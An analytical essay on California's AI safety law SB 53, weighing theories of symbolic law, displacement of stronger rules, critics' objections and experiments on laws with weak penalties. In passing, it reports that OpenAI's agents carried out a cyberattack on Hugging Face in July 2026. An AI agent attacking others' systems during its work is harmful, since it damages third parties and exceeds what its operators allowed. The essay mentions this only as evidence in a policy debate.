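Edelman thought laws worked mainly as symbols when people were anxious and could not easily tell whether a policy protected them. He did not think every law worked this way. Residents who ask for a traffic light, for example, know whether they got one. He also thought officials were often sincere, and that the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them.

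Catastrophic risk from AI meets his conditions unusually well. The danger frightens people, and few of them can judge a company's safety testing. They can also learn almost nothing about whether SB 53 worked from a year without a disaster, because a disaster would probably not have happened that year even without the law.

In *Symbolic Crusade* (Gusfield, 1986), first published in 1963, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied how laws can honor a group, using the American temperance movement as his case. He saw the campaign against alcohol as an effort by middle-class Americans to defend a social standing they were losing. For them, a law against drinking was partly a public declaration that theirs was the respectable way of life, and it could serve that purpose even if people kept drinking.

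SB 53 may have done something similar for people who worry about AI catastrophe, since a large state has now adopted their vocabulary. Gusfield drew on Freud to describe status politics as often a substitute satisfaction, according to the editors who republished part of the book as *Class Politics and Status Politics*. This suggests a risk that advocates will enjoy being taken seriously and ask for less. The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation shows little sign of this, as it reads like a list of demands.

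In his 1990 article "The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation", the legal scholar John Dwyer criticized laws that promise too much. Giovinazzo (2006), in *Defending Overstatement*, explains that for Dwyer a symbolic law sets a lofty goal, such as an environment free of risk, without specifying how to reach it. Dwyer's example was hazardous air pollutants. Graham found in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* that very strict duties on the regulator in this area produced little regulation.

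David Schoenbrod had made a related complaint about the whole Clean Air Act of 1970, which he had once worked to implement as an environmental lawyer. In *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (Schoenbrod, 1982), he recalls that the act's chief author promised all Americans clean air within the decade. The Senate passed its version without opposition, and only one House member voted against the House version. But some pollutants do harm at any level, so complete protection would have meant closing factories and roads. Congress left those decisions to federal and state officials. Schoenbrod concluded that the act's supporters could take credit for the benefits while distancing themselves from the costs.

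SB 53 does not fit Dwyer's description, because it requires companies to write and publish documents, which they can do. Schoenbrod's point about credit applies better, because a legislator who voted for SB 53 can claim to have acted to prevent mass death without having told any company to cancel a product.

In defending the Clean Air Act, Giovinazzo argues that Congress overstated its goals on purpose because it expected industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to resist. The act requires the EPA to set air standards on health grounds alone, and in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency cannot consider costs when setting them. Officials can be more practical when they later decide how to meet the standards, but they cannot use cost as an excuse for doing nothing. The overstatement was useful because the act attached it to a duty. SB 53 lacks that connection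 because its most alarming language is in its findings, which require nothing of officials.

### Who is deceiving whom?

Edelman allowed that officials could be sincere, and the German researcher Jens Newig also asked whether citizens take part in the deception. *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (Newig, 2007) treats Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995 as a model case of symbolic lawmaking. In polls from the preceding years, 86 percent of Germans supported speed limits during smog, and 72 percent supported banning traffic from cities when ozone passed certain limits. The car industry strongly opposed even temporary speed limits. The law achieved very little, yet newspaper coverage of the problem dropped abruptly.

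Newig thinks the law caused the drop in public interest, because attention to environmental problems usually declines much more smoothly. It may not have, since interest in most problems eventually fades. He measured attention mainly by counting articles in one left-wing newspaper, though other national papers showed the same pattern. This is only one case, but in it a weak law apparently quieted a strong public demand. He suggests that citizens can be willing to be deceived. A German driver could support clean air, believe the government had dealt with pollution, and keep driving.

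Newig judges how symbolic a law is by comparing its declared aim with the effects legislators could expect when they passed it. A law that fails even though legislators honestly hoped it would work is less symbolic, and his example is a German waste law of 1994. If legislators openly use a law to declare a value and claim no practical effect, the law falls outside his test because they deceive nobody.

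The result for SB 53 depends on which stated aim counts. Legislators could reasonably expect the act to increase transparency, the aim stated in its findings. They had much less reason to expect it to provide "guardrails" against catastrophe, the aim suggested by the governor's announcement. But it is hard to accuse Newsom of deceiving the public when he also said that the law did not do enough. Self-deception seems more plausible, since someone who uses a chatbot all day at work has good reason to hope that California has taken care of the problem.

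### When paperwork passes for compliance

A law can also become symbolic after it passes. In *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asked why so much workplace inequality remained fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Part of her answer was that courts had let employers decide what counted as complying with it.

In Waldman's account, a legislature first passes a vague law, such as a ban on discrimination that does not define discrimination. Lawyers and personnel managers then explain the law to their company, mostly as a risk of being sued. The company responds with policies, training sessions, a complaints procedure and perhaps a diversity office. Employees see these and assume the company is obeying the law, so fewer of them sue. When somebody does sue, judges begin by mentioning the procedures, then treat them as relevant, and finally accept their existence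 as proof of compliance, so even a complaints board that rejected every complaint could help a company win.

Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates end up supplying its content. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that companies came to treat such procedures as signs of compliance before judges did.

Waldman found much the same thing beginning in privacy law. One New York executive told him, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals he interviewed agreed. He also describes how Facebook misled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under a 2011 settlement that required regular privacy assessments. These relied on statements from company officers, so Facebook could routinely lie in them.

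Thirteen people is a small sample, and Waldman wrote in 2020 that it was too early to fully judge the process in privacy law. He also cites interviews by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan with leading privacy officers, several of whom saw legal rules as a minimum and wanted to do more. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, interviewed Waldman for the blog TeachPrivacy and called many corporate privacy programs "generally a good thing", though he accepted that the criticism had force.

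### Four routes to displacement

These theories suggest that SB 53 could make stronger duties less likely by lowering public demand for them, by being traded for them in the legislature, by preempting other laws, and by letting companies write the standards that courts later apply.

Murray Edelman and Newig describe the loss of public demand. I would be surprised

 if SB 53 had calmed many ordinary voters, since most of them have probably never heard of it. German smog was different, because people breathed it and the law was national news. SB 53 is more likely to reassure legislators and journalists. A committee chair who hears a question about AI disasters can now answer that California has a law on them, and may move on to housing. New incidents work against this effect, since each one reminds people that the problem remains. Whether a weak law lowers support for stricter policy is something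 that researchers can test in experiments.

Legislators can trade stronger duties for weaker ones without any change in public opinion. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 a "watered-down" bill, written to avoid alarming industry critics, although companies still quietly pushed back. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reported that tech companies liked the cuts to safety oversight and potential fines. A company that has accepted the weaker bill can then ask legislators to wait several years for results before they consider anything else. Moderate supporters may find that reasonable, leaving advocates of stronger rules with fewer votes.

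Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have directly displaced it. At most, the prospect of a milder law made the veto easier. Newsom commissioned his expert report immediately after the veto, so he could reject one bill without appearing to reject the whole subject. Any displacement by SB 53 would have to come after it was signed, for example if a bill requiring outside audits failed.

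Preemption is the most direct way weak language can displace enforceable duties, because it makes a stronger law legally ineffective even where the public and legislators want one. SB 53 already preempts California's cities and counties. The larger danger is that Congress will adopt something like SB 53 nationally and bar states from going further. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought the act could become a template for other states unless Washington overrode such laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom's signing statement also presented the act as a blueprint.

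A federal bill that barred state AI laws but kept California's definition of catastrophic risk could help opponents of state regulation, because it would probably look more responsible than the provision against state AI laws that the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the same text could do more harm in federal law than in state law, because California passes hundreds of bills a year and can repair a law fairly quickly, while Congress can take years to update one even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency set standards, change which companies are covered and respond to emergencies.

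Lauren Edelman's work points to the last route, company-written standards. SB 53 requires each large developer to write a framework and follow it. Suppose five developers publish the same lenient threshold for how much help a model may give with biological weapons, and somebody later sues one of them for negligence. The developer can argue that it did what every careful company does. Courts often accept industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, although Waldman notes that the custom itself has to be reasonable. The developers' threshold could then become the legal standard without any legislator or regulator having chosen it.

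This would take years, because judges formed their habits in employment law over a great many cases, and cases about frontier AI are rare. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack could be an early test, if the company defends itself by pointing to its own safety procedures. SB 53 also offers some protection. The frameworks are public, so critics can challenge a lenient threshold before a court sees it, and the act does not tell judges to treat compliance as a defense. Larger penalties would not prevent the problem, since companies produced the paper trails that Waldman describes while facing GDPR fines of up to 4 percent of revenue.

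### If the alternative was no law

The main reply to this argument is that California's only alternative to SB 53 was no law. Some of the best support comes from Stanford Law School's analysis, which is critical of SB 53 but describes SB 1047's limits on releasing models, mandatory audits and dedicated regulatory board as "politically rejected".

Other states had similar trouble. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills that year, of which only a dozen were AI safety bills and 33 were broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's. The consumer bills made little progress, and Colorado delayed its law. IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that comprehensive state AI laws have struggled against industry resistance and federal discouragement.

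Supporters of a law often have to accept weak terms to get it passed. Shapiro and Moran (2016), in *Regulatory Reform Since the APA*, studied decades of American laws meant to restrain federal agencies. Most had minimal effects, partly because they left agencies enough discretion to avoid the harsher requirements. Under divided government, the laws would not have passed without that discretion, because supporters had to win over presidents who wanted agencies to keep protecting public health.

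Critics can answer that SB 1047 passed the Legislature and failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it. His term ends in January 2027, so advocates who waited might have found a governor more willing to sign. There was therefore some chance of a stronger law, and the dispute is about how large that chance was.

An invented example shows how the case against SB 53 depends on how much it lowers the chance of a stronger law. Suppose a strong law is worth 100, SB 53 is worth 10 and no law is worth 0. If a strong law had a 20% chance of passing within five years without SB 53, waiting for one had an expected value of 20. With SB 53 in place, California has at least 10, plus another 90 if a strong law replaces it, so SB 53 is the better choice as long as the chance of a strong law stays above about 11%. If the chance without SB 53 was below 10%, SB 53 was the better choice even if it ruled out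 a strong law completely.

The answer also depends on how much SB 53 achieves. If it is worth only 2, the chance of a strong law must stay above about 18%, so even a small drop from 20% would make SB 53 a mistake. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the test of the act will be the value of the information it produces. Critics and supporters should both want to know whether officials have ever learned anything new from a framework or incident report, and whether anyone acted on it.

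Evidence on whether SB 53 prevented a stronger law is harder to find. If California passed an audit requirement in 2027, supporters would claim success, but critics could say that it would have come in 2026 without SB 53. Comparing California with states that have no such law would help a little, though few states resemble it. Researchers could repeat Newig's count of newspaper articles and look for a sudden drop after September 2025. Records of legislative hearings may be more useful. If legislators who once supported mandatory audits now oppose them and cite SB 53 as the reason, that would be good evidence of displacement. If they instead cite SB 53's reports as a reason to propose audits, the critics are probably wrong.

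## The case that the law is sending the wrong message

Supporters of SB 53 and critics who call it weak agree that catastrophic risk from AI belongs in the law, but the two groups who object to the law's message dispute that.

Critics who find catastrophic risk too speculative would be awkward allies for those who worry about present harms, because the first group wants fewer AI laws and the second wants more.

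### First wonder, then fear, then a statute

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson makes the fullest argument against legislating early. He starts with history. Catholic officials praised the printing press as a "divine art", then required papal approval for new books. In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid regulation.

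The elevator is his best example. Elisha Otis showed a crowd in 1854 that his brake would catch a falling platform, but a New York department store later removed its elevator because customers refused to ride in it. Courts dealt with accidents under the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care, but legislatures still passed detailed laws about ropes, brakes and operators. Minnesota required licensed attendants, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

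Dickinson argues that general law can usually handle AI in the same way. If a chatbot falsely reports that a mayor went to prison for bribery, and its maker learns of the error but keeps publishing it, defamation law already applies. If a self-driving car crashes and nobody can work out which part of the software failed, courts can apply an old doctrine that presumes carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it.

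He then gives reasons to think a special statute would do harm:

- Legislators lack the necessary knowledge. Researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question, so he doubts that anyone can write wise rules for generative AI now.
- Legislators get their knowledge from the industry. When California hurried through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative, it relied partly on language from lobbyists.
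- Officials cannot pursue every violation, so they choose their targets, perhaps for political reasons.
- Statutes age badly. Congress wrote an anti-hacking law in the 1980s, and by 2021 the government was defending a reading of it that would have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, but three justices dissented.

Dickinson concludes that the law should allow innovation by default and respond once someone suffers harm. He writes that "speculative fear is a poor substitute for reasoned response". He accepts that new technology often requires some legal innovation, though he thinks courts can usually supply it.

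Dickinson's AI examples are mostly defamation, car crashes and deceptive websites, and only part of his argument applies to SB 53. The act does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, and it leaves negligence law in place. His point about industry influence fits better. He warns that dominant companies present their own internal practices as the proper standard, and SB 53 turned the largest developers' voluntary safety policies into a legal duty. But the act's penalties apply only to large developers, which weakens the case that it protects them from small competitors.

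The Hugging Face hack may support Dickinson's argument better than any evidence about elevators. If California wins its unfair competition suit against OpenAI, he can say that an old, general law worked where SB 53's reporting rule did not.

### What a lawsuit cannot pay for

Waiting for harm works reasonably well when accidents are small and the person responsible can pay for them. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected damage is $500 million, but a court can take only the $2 billion the company has, so the company's expected liability is $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company $80 million more than it saved in expected liability.

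Dickinson's history also relies heavily on scares that faded. A history of asbestos or leaded gasoline would make early legislation look much better. Even the elevator is an ambiguous case, because its long safety record developed while those fussy statutes were in force.

Dickinson cites Sunstein, whose work only partly supports his argument. Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against possible harms without waiting for proof. He called it "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 illustrates the difficulty with its warning that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic". A rule that stopped a model from helping to design a pandemic might also stop it from helping to cure disease.

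Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* adds that people who picture a terrible outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is. He thinks this helps explain some legislation, and his examples of public fear include abandoned waste dumps and the pesticide Alar. SB 53 is open to this criticism because its definition of catastrophic risk gives exact figures for the size of the harm but none for its probability.

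But Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear*, kept a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, along with close attention to costs and benefits. Whether an AI law passes that test depends a good deal on what it costs. Suppose SB 53, a disclosure law, costs developers $50 million a year, and a catastrophe would do $50 billion of damage. The law would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A licensing law that cost $5 billion a year would have to lower it by 10 percentage points. So the objection from speculative fear is weaker against a disclosure law than against stricter laws.

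In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure, such as pandemics and climate change. He favors "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks experts can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each step from past events, and multiplying the probabilities.

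Multiplying estimates compounds their errors, so a low result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extremely capable AI at 50%, the chance that it has the wrong goals at 30%, and the chance that this ends in extinction at 20%. The product is 3%. If each guess is twice the true figure, the answer should be about 0.4%, and if each is half the true figure, it should be 24%. Surveys also differ. In one that Tokson cites, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, while a frequently cited survey of machine learning researchers found a median of 5% for such outcomes.

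SB 53 does not depend on any of these numbers, because its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A legislator could take a disaster of that size seriously while thinking the risk of extinction absurd.

Some of the conduct SB 53 lists is also no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The harm was far below SB 53's threshold, so the incident is good evidence that AI-run cyberattacks can happen but much weaker evidence that they will be catastrophic. Politicians still base their arguments on worse harms to come. Grube (2026) interviewed Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, and Schatz wanted Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened.

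### The people already being harmed

Some critics are more concerned with AI's present harms than with a hack of an AI company. Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute, complained in KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* that SB 1047 was too concerned with existential risk. She would rather ban facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination. In Scientific American, Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender pointed to management software that subjects workers to "run-of-the-mill wage theft". *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a civil rights coalition, covers hiring, housing and surveillance by immigration authorities.

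Their complaint is partly about priorities. In a statement to a Senate forum, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society urged lawmakers to respond to "the urgent concerns of their constituents rather than to unverifiable risks". An essay in Undark argued that "money and attention are finite". Some supporters of catastrophic-risk laws share this worry. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus backed SB 1047 but feared people would forget about other harms once the bill had been decided.

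They also suspect the companies' motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna's institute, called industry warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A company that warns of a future superintelligence makes its product sound powerful and shifts the conversation away from whose work it used to build it. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, described the Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI as a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a process the industry dominated.

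Organizers of a 2023 public statement on extinction risk answered in *Time* that most signatories were academics with no industry job. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the boom and the worry. But it accepts that executives who oppose regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

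SB 53 lets developers set their own danger thresholds, which gives this suspicion some support. Dickinson and Hanna would probably both dislike that arrangement.

### Do warnings of doom crowd out other worries?

The claim about attention can be tested, at least on ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

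Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

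If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should worry less about such harms than the control group. The table gives the main comparisons. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
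|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

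The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. Only one result looks like distraction, a fall of 0.42 in the second study that just missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with its result.

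Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages for an advocacy foundation, found that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs. If catastrophic language competes with immediate harms for the public's attention, the immediate harms seem to get more of it.

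This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. Survey respondents can rate every worry highly, while a committee with time for two AI bills has to leave out a third. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a statute may shape budgets and careers for years. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), interprets the experiments the same way and leaves open whether catastrophic narratives affect institutions' agendas and funding.

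### What legislatures did next

California's record since SB 53 gives the critics little support. Senator Wiener said in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the bill was never meant to cover every risk, and that other bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes. A year after SB 53 became law, the Legislature passed another batch of AI bills, summarized in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Legislators evidently still had time for protecting workers. One of the bills, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, which no other state had banned. That bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026.

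Congress gives the critics a stronger case. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft addressed catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Its supporters presented it mainly as a national version of laws like SB 53.

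More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject a proposal to preempt state AI laws. In their letter, Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), they argue that companies would call almost any state AI law a regulation of "development", including laws on civil rights and consumer fraud. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop even a winnable case to avoid years of litigation. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that people would lose jobs and housing because of discriminatory systems.

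According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan, who became the bill's Democratic sponsor, wrote that she was moved by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Fear of a dangerous model thus helped win support for a bill that could weaken protections against discrimination, which is close to what the critics predicted. But the damage would come from preemption, and a bill can address catastrophic risk without preempting state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group worried about catastrophic AI, told ArcaMax that he liked the bill's focus on loss of control but opposed the preemption, partly because state laws did more for children and consumers.

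### When a successful signal does damage

The expressive theories behind the case for SB 53 explain how a law can change behavior, but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose the act persuades a company to move ten engineers from checking a hiring tool for bias to checking whether a model can help with biological weapons. A supporter would count this as a success. If the critics focused on present harms are right, job applicants are now less protected, and it would have been better if the company had ignored the law. Anchoring has the same problem, because states that copy a definition also copy its mistakes.

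The argument about displacement changes too. If Dickinson is right, a weak law that prevents a strict one benefits the public, and SB 53's small penalties are among its better features. Critics like Hanna would find the law's effect harder to judge. They might welcome it if SB 53 calmed legislators' fears of catastrophe, but not if those legislators also concluded that their work on AI was done.

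## Experiments on laws with weak sanctions

Supporters of SB 53 expect companies to respond to the law even though they could afford to break it, while critics who want a stricter law expect SB 53 to satisfy legislators and voters too soon. Researchers have tested similar predictions on students, survey respondents, Swiss voters and government officials. None of these tests involved an AI law, so their value depends on how closely each one resembles the situation under SB 53.

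### A fine too small to matter

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied "mild law", their term for a rule with a penalty too small to make obeying it worthwhile. Participants played a public-goods game in groups of three, in which each player could keep money or contribute it to a shared pot that benefited everyone.

Suppose three players each have $10, and the experimenter multiplies the money in the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $15. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she contributes, so she does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. Keeping it is still better if she is fined 20 cents for each dollar kept, because she has 80 cents left, but a fine of 60 cents would leave her with 40 cents and make contributing the better choice.

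Tyran and Feld found that severe fines almost eliminated free-riding. A mild fine did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for the same fine, they contributed about three times as much as players with no fine or an imposed one, according to *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003).

The vote seems to have worked because players learned from it what others intended to do. Anyone who planned to keep her money would have been better off without the fine, so a vote for it suggested that the voter meant to contribute. Tyran and Feld found that voting for a mild law made people expect cooperation, and that people tended to obey when they expected many others to. The groups that adopted the fine may also have had more cooperative members to begin with.

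This is discouraging for SB 53, because the Legislature imposed the act without a vote by the companies. Publicly supporting a bill is closer to voting for it, but reveals less than a vote did in the laboratory. A company that intends to disclose as little as possible loses almost nothing by supporting a disclosure law with small fines, and it may hope to prevent a stricter one.

Imposed rules do better in some other experiments. McAdams and Nadler describe one by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, who used a game much like the assurance game, where cooperating is the risky choice. They added a 10% chance of a $2 punishment for playing safe, but kept the expected payoffs the same by raising the payoff for playing safe by 20 cents. Significantly more people cooperated after the change.

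McAdams and Nadler have doubts about this result. The word "punished" in the instructions may have led participants to guess what the experimenters wanted to see. A cautious person might also avoid a small chance of losing $2, even with fair compensation. Still, the contrast with Tyran and Feld is what the theory of focal points predicts. An imposed rule without an effective sanction can help people who already want to cooperate if others will, but it does much less when each person gains by not cooperating.

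In another public-goods experiment, players in groups of four could see what the others contributed and punish them for it. When the experimenters added a mild legal sanction, players punished each other less, but compliance still rose and cost less to enforce. If companies and their critics behave like these players, journalists and employees may put a little less pressure on AI developers once the Attorney General is responsible for enforcement, though not so much less that the law does harm.

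### Obeying a spinner

McAdams and Nadler tested whether a message could change behavior without a fine, even when following it left one player with less than the other. They used a game called Hawk/Dove, which resembles two drivers reaching a crossroads at the same moment. Each would rather go first, but both would rather wait than crash. The payoffs were in real dollars.

| A player's own choice | Payoff if the other plays Dove | Payoff if the other plays Hawk |
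|---|---|---|
| Dove (give way) | $1 | $0 |
| Hawk (insist) | $2 | −$1 |

The researchers recruited 103 undergraduates. Eight served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions, an experimenter spun a spinner before each round to indicate which player should be Hawk and which Dove, and the students knew they were free to ignore it. In other sessions, a student leader wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. The researchers picked some leaders by lottery and others by their scores on a quiz about a recent state election.

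| Source of the message | Share of choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader picked by lottery | 74% |
| Leader picked by quiz | 76% |

Among players who received no message, 51% happened to choose what the message would have recommended. Overall, a message raised compliance by about 21 percentage points. Students followed the quiz winners more than the spinner, but there was no detectable difference between the two kinds of leader.

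A player whom the spinner assigns to Dove has a good reason to obey it, because she expects her opponent to play Hawk, and getting nothing is better than losing a dollar. Before the spin, both players can also expect to gain from having a spinner, since they average $1 a round if both always follow it and 50 cents if each plays Hawk half the time at random. The students came to treat following the spinner as a matter of fairness, and they objected much more to an opponent who played Hawk when assigned Dove than to one who played Dove when assigned Hawk.

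The experiment was small, with two sessions for each kind of message and only a few dollars at stake. The researchers also avoided mentioning law, so they tested the effect of pointing to an outcome, not the effect of a statute. The result applies only to situations like Hawk/Dove, where both sides want to avoid a clash, so it would not apply to an AI company that prefers to keep its safety assessments private whatever its rivals do.

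At least one dispute among AI companies may fit. Suppose two developers each want the industry to adopt their own scale for dangerous capabilities, but both would accept the other's scale over having two. A legislature could settle the matter by writing one definition into law. The experiment supports this fairly modest use of law well.

### The one-franc fine

Evidence from real laws is harder to find, because most laws come with police, courts and fines that people notice. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) examines an unusually good case in Switzerland. In 1951, five cantons (states) fined people who did not vote, usually one franc, then worth less than a dollar. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine.

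Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across all cantons from 1951 to 1999, allowing for age, education, unemployment and population. On average, abolishing the duty to vote lowered turnout by 6 percentage points if larger cantons count for more, and by 10 if all cantons count equally. A one-franc fine is unlikely to have that much effect by itself.

She checked this by looking at postal voting, which the cantons introduced at different times. Voting by post saved people a trip to the polls, which for most was worth more than one franc. If as little as one franc affected whether people voted, postal voting should have raised turnout, but turnout did not rise detectably.

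The average conceals large differences between the cantons. In the table, each range shows the estimates with and without weighting by population.

| Canton | Fall in turnout after abolition (percentage points) | The same, allowing for the canton's own long-term trend |
|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 16.5 to 18.4 | 14.3 to 14.6 |
| St. Gallen | 7.4 to 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 4.7 to 7.9 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Zurich | 0.7 to 1.5 | Turnout rose by 5.2 to 5.7 |

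Aargau provides most of the evidence. In St. Gallen, turnout fell sharply before the law changed, so politicians there may have abolished a duty that people were already ignoring. Funk points out that the law's effect is hard to estimate in the last column, because the trends leave little variation for the law to explain. Even so, a finding that depends so heavily on one canton deserves less confidence than the average suggests.

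Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten. Funk suggests that people there may have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the fine as the price of staying home, as parents did at the day-care centers. This explanation is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a somewhat larger fine always works better than a token one. Very large fines would probably work, as Funk also expects.

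About 80 percent of voters in Aargau were still obeying the duty when it ended, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the other cantons. The duty therefore seems to have mattered most where most people already complied. Funk studied the end of a weak duty rather than its introduction, so the closest parallel for AI would be a federal law that overrode SB 53. If the leading developers are like the voters of Aargau, losing the state duty could weaken their safety practices even though they had never feared the fines.

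However, Swiss officials collected the franc routinely, by sending a yearly bill or adding it to people's taxes, and in earlier times by sending an officer to the door. The fine reminded people every year that they were supposed to vote. SB 53's maximum penalty is more than a million times larger, but the Attorney General has to go to court to collect it. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that much of a law's expressive impact depends on its enforcement. A small fine collected every year may therefore send a clearer message than a large penalty that is never imposed.

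### Learning what other people think

A law might also change behavior by changing beliefs. The British government announced a national lockdown on the evening of March 23, 2020, a day after the prime minister had encouraged people to enjoy parks and open spaces. *How laws affect the perception of norms*, by Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, uses an international survey about the pandemic that was already under way to compare British answers before and after the announcement with answers from other countries on the same days. The data include more than 99,000 responses from up to 58 countries.

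Survey respondents said what they thought of four measures and what they believed their compatriots thought. Galbiati and colleagues calculated how far those beliefs were from the views that others reported.

| Measure | Change in how many compatriots people believed supported it (percentage points) | Change in the error of those beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | +14.0 | −3.9 |
| Closing stores | +12.9 | −6.0 |
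| Avoiding social gatherings | +7.4 | −6.2 |
| Not shaking hands | +3.1 | −0.3 (not significant) |

People's own opinions barely changed. Most Britons had already supported strict measures but had underestimated how many others did, and the lockdown announcement corrected their estimates. The announcement had much less effect on beliefs about handshakes, which had already been fairly accurate.

Britain enforced the rules lightly. Police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, compared with more than a million in France, and had instructions to prefer discussion and education. Yet the time people spent in parks fell by 29 percentage points compared with the start of the year. Closed shops and fear of the virus could also have kept people at home, and the researchers could not directly link individuals' movements to their beliefs. The British case was also unusually dramatic. Across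 lockdowns in all the surveyed countries, the effect on beliefs about staying at home was 7.2 points, about half the British effect.

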